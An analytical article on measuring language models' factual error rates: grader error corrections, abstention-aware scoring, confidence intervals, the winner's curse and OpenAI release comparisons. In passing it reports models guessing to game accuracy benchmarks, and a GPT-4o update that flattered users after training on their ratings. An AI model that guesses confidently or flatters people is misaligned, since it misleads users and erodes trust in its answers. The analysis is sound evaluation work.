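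The next table gives OpenAI's results for these conversations, with web browsing on. The number of wrong claims per response and the share of responses with any error are calculated from the published figures. The share is calculated as if errors were independent and every response had the average number of claims.

| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
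| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Wrong claims per response (calculated) | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| Responses with any error (calculated) | 29% | 70% | 48% | 66% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |

gpt-5-thinking makes about 7.5 claims per response, given 7.2 correct claims and an error rate of 4.5%. The chance that all of them are right is 0.955^7.5, or 71%, so 29% of responses should contain at least one error. OpenAI reports errors in 4.8% of responses, but that figure counts only major errors, while the 4.5% of claims includes minor ones.

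Severity could explain the whole gap between 29% and 4.8%. If errors are independent and 0.65% of claims contain a major error, then 4.8% of responses would contain at least one major error, and about one error in seven would be major. Part of the gap could also arise because a few bad responses contain most of the errors. This clustering is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the 4.8% of responses would then need about seven errors each, nearly as many as the average response has claims.

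Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between an error in one claim and an error in the next. But they measured it within each answer, so the result doesn't show whether some answers have far more errors than others. FActScore's results suggest that they do, because ChatGPT was much less accurate about obscure people than about famous ones. Differences in answer length also lower the 29% slightly. If half the answers had one claim and half had 14, the figure would be 26%.

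A user who only wants to avoid serious mistakes can look at the 4.8% figure. Someone who plans to publish a response unchecked needs the share of responses with any error, which OpenAI's figures don't give. That share could be anywhere from 4.8% to about 29%, or slightly higher if errors tend to fall in separate responses.

### How grader mistakes distort a low error rate

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it catches, and specificity is the share of correct claims that it passes. The error rate it reports is

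observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 checks 10,000 claims, 100 of which are wrong, it flags 80 of the wrong claims. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 correct claims, or 2%. The grader therefore reports 278 errors, a rate of 2.8%, and most of them are false alarms.

| True error rate | Observed error rate |
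|---|---|
| 20% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 0% | 2.0% |

When the true error rate halves from 20% to 10%, the observed rate falls by 44%. When it halves from 1% to 0.5%, the observed rate falls by only 14%. The grader would still mark 2% of a perfect model's claims as errors. It is good enough to compare weak models, but it hides most of a very accurate model's progress.

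Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the grader above, the two effects cancel out when the true error rate is about 9%.

A small rise in specificity can also look like progress. Suppose a new model still makes errors in 1% of its claims but writes more plainly, so the grader rejects 1.5% of its correct claims instead of 2%. The observed error rate falls from 2.8% to 2.3%. Halving the model's errors instead would have lowered the observed rate by less.

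### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a laboratory knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can turn the formula around:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed rate of 2.78% then gives (0.0278 − 0.02) ÷ 0.78, or 1%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. To estimate the two inputs, people label a sample of claims that the grader has also judged.

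The correction works badly when the observed rate is close to the grader's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used it to estimate how often pairs of review comments were similar. In the human-labelled sample, the grader recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The study set any observed rate below that to zero. Two more such mistakes would have raised the false-alarm rate to 5.3%.

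*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because sensitivity plus specificity is then barely above 1. The correction divides by that sum minus 1, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any uncertainty in the inputs.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently. People label a random sample, which gives an unbiased but imprecise error rate. The grader judges the same sample and a much larger set of claims, and the difference between its two rates helps to correct for an unrepresentative sample. A refined version, PPI++, is

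estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the large set − grader's rate on the sample)

where λ is a weight chosen to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose people find errors in 1.1% of a sample, and the grader reports 3.0% on that sample and 2.8% on the large set. The sample seems to contain slightly more errors than usual. With λ at 0.3, the estimate is 1.1 + 0.3 × (2.8 − 3.0), or 1.04%. A grader whose verdicts track the truth closely gets a higher weight, and a useless one gets a weight near zero.

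Automatic grading saves the least human work when errors are rare, which is also when reliability is hardest to prove. Suppose the grader still has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and can judge an unlimited number of claims. To measure a true error rate of 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 6,100 claims without the grader. PPI++ reduces that to about 4,700. The Rogan–Gladen correction raises it to about 21,000, so the laboratory would do better to ignore the grader than to use that correction. At a true error rate of 30%, measured to within two percentage points, PPI++ cuts the number of labels from about 2,000 to about 660.

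Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays valid when the labelled sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. They also reduce the correction's uncertainty by choosing which kinds of answers people label. When the error rate is low, most of the labelled claims should be correct ones, because false alarms are the main source of uncertainty. But their method requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the labelled sample and the test. That may not hold if the labels come from an old model's answers and the new model writes differently.

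Both corrections also assume that human labels are correct. OpenAI's experience suggests that people can miss errors that a grader with web access finds. If so, correcting the grader to match the human labels would make the estimate less accurate.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Once the grader has marked the answers, the laboratory has to decide how refusals affect the score. The table rescores the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues report for o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong). A right answer earns one point, a refusal earns zero, and the penalty for a wrong answer varies.

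| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini, per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | −651 | −212 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 points, the level at which the two models tie. With a penalty of one point or more, both score lower than a model that never answers, which gets zero.

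The case that Kalai and colleagues make against accuracy-only tests starts with a base model, which has finished pretraining but has had no later training. A base model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so it can sort statements into valid and invalid by calling a statement valid when its probability is above a set threshold. If it sorts badly, it will also write falsehoods. For a sorting test with equal numbers of valid and invalid statements, they prove that

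share of output that is false ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ invalid statements) − δ

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid with how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

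For facts that follow no pattern, the bound depends on how many of them appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating what a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can't work them out. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

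error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, E is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the bound is 18.9% minus δ. With a million examples it is only 7.7% minus δ, so the simple 20% rule needs a very large training set.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model's δ is large. Later training can move a model in that direction, but accuracy-only tests discourage this because guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

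### Confidence thresholds and their costs

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

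which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, and 90% gives a penalty of nine. For 75% the formula gives three points, although the paper prints two.

Some school examinations have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated openly because a model can't adjust its caution to a hidden penalty. Testing the same model at several thresholds would also show whether it answers more selectively as the penalty for errors rises. They want established benchmarks to adopt the rule because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

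It isn't clear how much of the problem comes from the benchmarks. The proof shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but it doesn't measure how strongly public benchmarks influence training. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain on 52% of SimpleQA questions while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing. A developer can evidently train a more cautious model if it accepts a slightly lower accuracy score.

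Models may also be poor judges of their own confidence. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had 11 models list the information needed to answer a question and rate their confidence in each item. The models answered only if the average rating reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced the share of questions answered from 94.5% to 87.6%, but increased accuracy on those questions only from 88.5% to 89.7%. If the ratings had been a good guide, the stricter threshold should have removed more of the errors.

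Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten small open models and found that some of the information needed to decide whether to answer or refuse exists inside them. The difference between a model's strongest tendency to begin an answer and its strongest tendency to begin a refusal distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every test. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A simple decision rule trained on the models' internal activity made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often. This supports the view that better training could reduce guessing, at least in small models.

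Abstaining also reduces the number of right answers. In Şenol's test, models using ordinary step-by-step reasoning had to answer every question, and they got 86.9% right and 13.1% wrong. With the 90% threshold, they got about 78.7% right and 8.9% wrong, giving up roughly two right answers for each wrong one they avoided. By the scoring rule above, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses at least about two points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 66%. A doctor might accept that trade, but someone brainstorming quiz questions probably wouldn't.

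No single penalty suits both users, and Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which depends on the task and the user. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores the size of an error and has no category for a hedged answer or a request for clarification.

### Three hallucination rates from the same answers

Jackson and colleagues designed the AA-Omniscience score to account for abstention. Its questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A software agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. The models have no web search and are told to answer only when confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The instructions don't give a numerical confidence threshold, a detail Kalai and colleagues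 consider important.

With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the three main measures are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that refused every question would score zero and would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in the original results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it rare in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

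Their hallucination rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model didn't answer correctly. OpenAI uses the same term for the share of all SimpleQA questions that the model answers wrongly. A third measure, which Şenol calls the answered error rate, is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. The table shows all three for OpenAI's SimpleQA results.

| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
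|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 40% | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 5% | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong ÷ attempted questions | 42% | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 89% | 33% | 99% |
| Right minus wrong, in points | +15 | −4 | −51 |

Depending on the formula, the hallucination rate for gpt-5-thinking is 40% of all questions, 42% of the questions it attempted, or 89% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The choice of formula also changes which model looks better. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini has a lower rate by the first and third formulas, but gpt-5-thinking is more likely to be correct when it gives an answer. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the rate for attempted questions.

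The same reversal appears in AA-Omniscience's original results. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy and an index of 4.8, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. Haiku's rate was little more than half of Opus's because Haiku often refused to answer. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 46% for Opus.

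### Leaving things out of long answers

In a long answer, a model can avoid errors by leaving out facts it is unsure of, without saying "I don't know". FActScore doesn't penalize this. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored similarly, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography while ChatGPT made 37. They recommend publishing the number of claims and the share of refusals with every score.

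An answer's length alone can change its error rate per claim. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. To test Min and colleagues' suggestion that early mistakes might cause later ones, they put a false statement in the first sentence and found that the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. They concluded that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and less reliable details later. A developer could therefore lower the error rate per claim just by making answers shorter.

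OpenAI's production figures include the number of correct claims, so they allow a rough check for this. Per response, gpt-5-thinking made 0.8 fewer wrong claims than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones. The faster gpt-5-main made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o and 0.9 fewer correct ones, so it lost more than two correct claims for each error it avoided. Its error rate per claim was still 26% lower. The omitted claims may have been padding, but if users needed them, the 26% overstates the improvement.

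## How to tell a real gain from noise between two versions

A new version of a model can score better than the old one by luck, even if the grading is accurate. Suppose last week's checkpoint made an error in 5.0% of its answers and this week's made one in 4.5%. The model may have improved, or it may have been lucky on a few prompts and would lose its lead on a different set.

### The standard error of an error rate

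Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that the designers could have used. Another sample would have given a slightly different error rate. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the error rate and n is the number of questions. For 50 errors in 1,000 answers it is 0.69 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 3.6% to 6.4%, and a rate of 4.5% is well inside it. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

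The formula accounts only for chance in which questions are chosen and how the model answers them. It ignores unrepresentative prompts and grader error. Grader error can matter a lot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they left out the choice of grader model and the wording of its instructions.

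### Several claims from one answer

Many factuality tests check several claims per answer, and those claims aren't independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get every date in a biography wrong. Counting each date as separate evidence makes the error rate look more precise than it is.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of claims from the same answer. The terms raise the standard error when claims in an answer tend to be right or wrong together. If every answer has m claims, and r is the correlation between any two of them, the formula reduces to

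clustered standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (m − 1)r)

The table applies it to 1,000 answers with eight claims each, 5% of them wrong.

| Correlation between claims | Standard error, in points | Equivalent number of independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 4,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the eight claims are either all correct or all wrong, so checking eight gives no more information than checking one. Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three existing tests. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the effect varies this much between tests, a laboratory has to calculate the correction from its own results.

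### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

The simplest comparison treats the two error rates as separate measurements and combines their standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

With 1,000 prompts for each version, and rates of 5.0% and 4.5%, this comes to 0.95 points, nearly twice the difference itself.

A paired comparison gives both versions the same prompts and compares them one prompt at a time. If both versions are right, or both are wrong, the prompt says nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of tests about videos, uses the approximation

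standard error of the difference ≈ √(d ÷ n)

where d is the share of prompts on which one version is right and the other wrong. If the versions disagree on 3% of 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls from 0.95 points to 0.55. Miller calls this reduction free, because it needs no extra prompts. It works because models tend to find the same questions hard.

### How many prompts a half-point gain requires

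Before running a test, a laboratory can calculate how many prompts it needs. It first chooses a significance level, the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and then the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The usual choices are 5% and 80%, which correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. The number of prompts is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ gain²

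A fall in the error rate from 5.0% to 4.5% is a gain of 0.005. Without pairing, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.045 × 0.955, or 0.0905, so each version needs about 28,000 prompts to detect the gain. With pairing, the variance is roughly the rate at which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 3% of prompts, about 9,400 prompts are enough.

Those 9,400 prompts should produce about 282 disagreements. The new version would correct about 165 of the old one's errors and make about 117 new ones, for a net gain of about 48. If the versions were equally good, the net figure would typically differ from zero by about 17 in either direction (the square root of 282), so a gain of 48 would be unlikely to be noise.

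The saving depends on how often the two versions disagree. For a starting error rate of 5%, the next table shows how many prompts are needed to detect a half-point gain, and the smallest gain that 1,000 prompts would detect with 80% power.

| Share of prompts on which the versions disagree | Prompts needed for a half-point gain | Smallest gain detectable with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,100 | 0.9 points |
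| 3% | 9,400 | 1.5 points |
| 4.75% | 14,900 | 1.9 points |
| 9% (unrelated errors) | 28,400 | 2.4 points |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs on many tests and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score. At a 5% error rate, this implies that the two models disagree on about 4.75% of prompts. Two checkpoints of the same model probably disagree less often, so 3% is plausible, but a laboratory should measure it. Wang's data come from tests that mark whole answers right or wrong, so the rule may not hold for error rates per claim.

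### Asking the same question more than once

A model can answer the same prompt correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Wang separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces only the prediction noise.

Pairing and averaging can help a lot on a small test such as HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of them, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Either method alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

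When prompts are plentiful, adding new ones is more efficient than averaging several answers to each, because new prompts reduce both kinds of noise. Suppose two-thirds of the variance in the half-point example comes from prediction noise. With five answers per prompt, the laboratory would need about 4,400 prompts instead of 9,400, but it would have to collect and grade 22,000 answers from each version.

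Charts of a model's score during training also don't show data noise. Every point usually comes from the same questions, so the line shows only how much the score varies between checkpoints. Wang points out that one version can lead another throughout training without the lead being statistically significant. In one example on 500 programming problems, a model led at every step, but an unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference and a paired analysis found only weak evidence of one. Averaging the answers over five consecutive checkpoints made the lead clearly significant.

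### What a set of 1,000 prompts can detect

Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference. For a model with a 5% error rate, a three-point gain would remove more than half of its errors, which a weekly update is unlikely to do.

If one version is right and the other wrong on 3% of prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts will usually detect a fall in the error rate from 5.0% to 3.5%. It has only a 15% chance of detecting a fall to 4.5%, and in about one in six such tests the better version will make more errors than the old one.

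In the earlier comparison of difficult and ordinary prompts, the fall from 300 errors to 150 is eight standard errors, even without pairing. The evidence for the fall from ten errors to five is strongest if the new version corrects five of the old errors and makes no new ones. But if the two versions were equally good, all five disagreements would still favor the same version about 6% of the time, so even this result is not quite significant at the 5% level.

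A small test can also hide a decline. On a set of difficult conversations about extremism in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of acceptable responses fell from 94.3% for the previous model to 90.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the two as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. All six published scores on this set are consistent with a set of 53 conversations, and if that was its size, the drop amounts to two conversations. Such a result can't show that the new model is as safe as the old one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* makes the same point about some comparisons on 200 questions, where a finding of no significant difference "establishes very little".

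### Keeping the best of many checkpoints

In practice, the laboratory may test many new versions rather than just one and keep the one with the lowest error rate. That version will often be one of the luckiest, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

Suppose a laboratory tests 16 new checkpoints and last week's version on the same 1,000 prompts. All have a true error rate of 5%, and any two disagree on 3% of prompts. The variance of the difference between two scores is split equally between them, so chance typically moves each score by √(0.015 ÷ 1,000), or 0.39 percentage points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected lead of the luckiest candidate as 1.03 times that amount for four candidates and 1.77 times for 16. The best of the 16 should therefore seem to beat last week's version by about 0.7 points, and the laboratory would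 report a fall from 5.0% to 4.3% even though the true error rate had not changed.

A significance test on the winner doesn't solve the problem. If the new checkpoints are no better than the old one, the chance of a significant gain is 2.5% for a single checkpoint but about 19% for the best of these 16.

The simplest remedy is to retest the winner and the old version on prompts that played no part in the choice, because the winner's earlier luck doesn't carry over to them. The new set still has to be large. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the average bias from their reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about six points.

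The alternative is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, so with 16 checkpoints each gain must be significant at about 0.3% instead of 5%. On 1,000 prompts, the winner would need a lead of 1.6 points instead of 1.1. Detecting a true half-point gain with 80% power would take about 17,300 prompts instead of 9,400, and every checkpoint would have to answer them all, so retesting only the winner usually requires less testing.

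Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when the checkpoints are similar, because their chance errors are correlated. Yang and Chen calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) that 27 related versions can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They chose 27 because Meta had reportedly tested that many versions of Llama 4 privately before one release and published the best.

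Outsiders usually can't make this correction, since they don't know how many versions a company tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined the effect of undisclosed testing on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. In its simulation, privately testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 rating points. Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden attempts a company could have made before its published lead would lose statistical support. On another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, they found that 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models lacked such support even assuming each company had tested only one version.

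### Tuning against the same prompts

A laboratory can also overstate its progress by using one prompt set repeatedly. Suppose engineers try a change each week and keep it if errors fall on their 1,000 prompts. Some changes will reduce errors in general, and others will just happen to suit those prompts. The engineers keep both kinds, so over time the model fits the prompt set better than it fits other prompts.

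*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why reusing a test during development is harder to correct for than choosing among 16 finished checkpoints. If the candidates are fixed in advance, the laboratory can count them and correct for the number. But when each result influences what the engineers try next, the model is no longer independent of the test, and counting the versions tested understates the problem.

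Hu and Tang measured the effect with small Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and school mathematics tasks. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of items and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the resulting instructions on 600 separate items. With 16 items for selection, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate items. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

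The overstatement doesn't build up without limit from one update to the next. If last week's version won partly by luck, this week's version has to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang found that later gains were less overstated than the model for a fresh test set would predict, which fits this explanation. A series of small announced gains can therefore add up to roughly the right total plus whatever luck remains in the latest score.

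Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found a milder effect. They trained 36,000 small models on image and language tasks and chose among 30 training settings using either the test set or separate data. Tuning on the test set inflated scores, but in 20 of 24 cases on the three main tasks, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The ranking of models barely changed. They also cite earlier studies in which researchers built new versions of two well-known image tests. Accuracy fell, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, but the models stayed in roughly the same order.

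These results suggest that reusing a large test is unlikely to make a worse model look like the best one when all the models have had the same tuning. They are weaker evidence that a half-point gain between weekly checkpoints is real, since even the one-point gap at the low end of Hu and Tang's results with 256 items is twice that size.

The best protection is a set of prompts that engineers never see and use only for a final check. Each check reveals a little about the set, so the laboratory eventually has to replace it. To make it last longer, Dwork and colleagues propose comparing a model's results on the development data with its results on the hidden set. If the two are close, the engineers learn only that. If they differ, the engineers see the hidden-set result with random noise added. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a system for machine-learning competitions that counts a new entry as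 progress only if it clearly beats the previous best. A laboratory that ignores small gains on its main prompt set gets some of the same protection.

### Live trials

A live trial, or A/B test, uses real conversations instead of the laboratory's prompts. The company randomly assigns users to the old or new version. With enough users, the two groups will have similar interests and ask similar questions, so a difference in results that is too large to be chance comes from the version. Comparing this week's conversations with last week's would be less reliable, because an election or the start of exams could change what people ask. One person may also have dozens of conversations, so the company has to cluster its standard errors by user.

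The drawback is that the company can't directly observe whether an answer was true. OpenAI says it measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, among other things. A company can also count the conversations users flag for factual errors and the messages in which users correct the model. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks for a stranger's birthday won't notice if the date is wrong, and may give the answer a thumbs up for being quick and clear.

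User flags are a weak signal of accuracy. Suppose 5% of answers contain an error and users flag one in 50 of those, or 0.1% of all answers. If the error rate falls to 4.5%, the flag rate falls to 0.09%. Detecting that change takes about 1.5 million answers per group, more than 50 times as many as an unpaired test with graded answers needs. A large company can collect that many answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post about a withdrawn update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

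More data can't correct for a change in how often users notice mistakes. If a new version makes just as many errors but writes more convincingly, users might flag one error in 60 instead of one in 50. Flags would fall by 17% with no gain in accuracy. A version that links to its sources could get more flags without being less accurate, because users would find more of its errors.

To measure factual errors in live use, a company has to grade a random sample of conversations from each group. The two groups ask different questions, so their answers can't be paired, and detecting a half-point gain again requires about 28,000 graded answers per version.

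### Two cases in which tests and live use disagreed

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in offline tests and a small live trial. OpenAI had tested its component changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but the company initially judged that they may have caused the flattery in combination. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

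The ratings also helped to decide the release. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a model trained partly to earn good ratings was likely to do well in a trial that counted them. None of the trial's measures could show the flattery in enough detail. OpenAI saw the problem clearly only after the full release, when it had monitored early usage and feedback for two days.

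In August 2026 the disagreement went the other way, when GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm but not in its live trial. In the simulations, 90.1% of Sol's responses complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, so the share that broke them tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored only 85.2%, so whether Sol's score is a gain or a decline depends on which version is the baseline.

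OpenAI has not explained the disagreement. Real users may seldom behave like the simulated ones, which OpenAI designed to be adversarial. OpenAI also runs its tests of disallowed content without the product's safeguards. If it ran this test the same way, those safeguards could have prevented some bad responses in the trial. Or the trial may have been too small to detect a real change. Suppose each group had a million conversations, and one in 1,000 concerned self-harm. If the share of those with a bad response doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the count would rise only from five to ten, which could easily be chance.

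Neither case measured factual accuracy. The GPT-4o update shows that users can prefer a version that is worse in a way the trial doesn't measure, and a trial could miss factual errors for the same reason. Those errors might also take longer to discover than flattery, which is noticeable in the tone of a reply, because a wrong date looks just like a right one. The GPT-5.6 case shows that a change on difficult prompts may not appear in ordinary use, so the 60% cut in factual errors that OpenAI reported for Sol might be smaller for users. OpenAI gave no matching figure from its live trial.

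## Whether successive releases improve steadily

New versions of OpenAI's models usually make fewer factual errors than the ones they replace. The table lists 11 comparisons between a newer model and an older one, from April 2025 to October 2026. In four, the newer model made more errors.

The figures come from OpenAI's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, and from press accounts of its announcements. The first row is from the card for o3 and o4-mini, and the second is from an OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The October 2025 results are from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are from Aigazine, and those for GPT-5.5 Instant are from TokenFeed. The August 2026 rows are from OpenAI's report on that month's update, the September row is from Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol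 and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), and the last two rows are from the news site Infobae (2026).

| Date | Newer model | Older model | Test | Change in factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | o1 | PersonQA, short questions about people | Up from 16% to 33% of questions |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Production conversations | Down from 12.7% to 4.5% of claims |
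| October 2025 | GPT-5, 3 October version | GPT-5, 15 August version | SimpleQA | Up from 49% to 52% of questions |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | Up from 1.1% to 1.5% of claims |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | The same prompts | Down from 1.5% to 0.8% of claims |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes prompts | Down 52.5% |
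| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Three difficult sets | Down roughly 60% on each |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | The same three sets | Down roughly 30% on two, over 60% on one |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Conversations flagged by users | Down by about half |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October version | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October version | Six measures | Up on all six |
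| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October version | GPT-5.6 Luna | The same measures | Down |

### Which results can be compared

Each row shows which of two models did better on the same test. Results from different rows usually can't be combined, because some rows report wrong answers to short questions, others report wrong claims in long responses, and several give only a percentage change. Three successive releases are measured on the same scale in only two cases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the two October versions of GPT-6 Luna.

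Even the figures for a single model can change from one system card to the next. OpenAI published error rates for GPT-5's reasoning model at launch and again four months later as a baseline for GPT-5.2.

| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% |

The share of wrong claims fell by three-quarters, while the share of responses with a major error rose by half. A better model should have lowered both, so OpenAI almost certainly changed the test.

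The size of the figures is further evidence of this. In August 2025 the model made about 7.5 claims per response. At that length, an error rate of 1.1% would give about eight wrong claims per 100 responses, yet about seven responses in 100 had a major error. Nearly every error would have to be major, whereas in August about one in seven appeared to be. For one in seven errors to be major, each response would need about 47 claims. OpenAI may have changed what it counts as an error, or used prompts that call for much longer answers.

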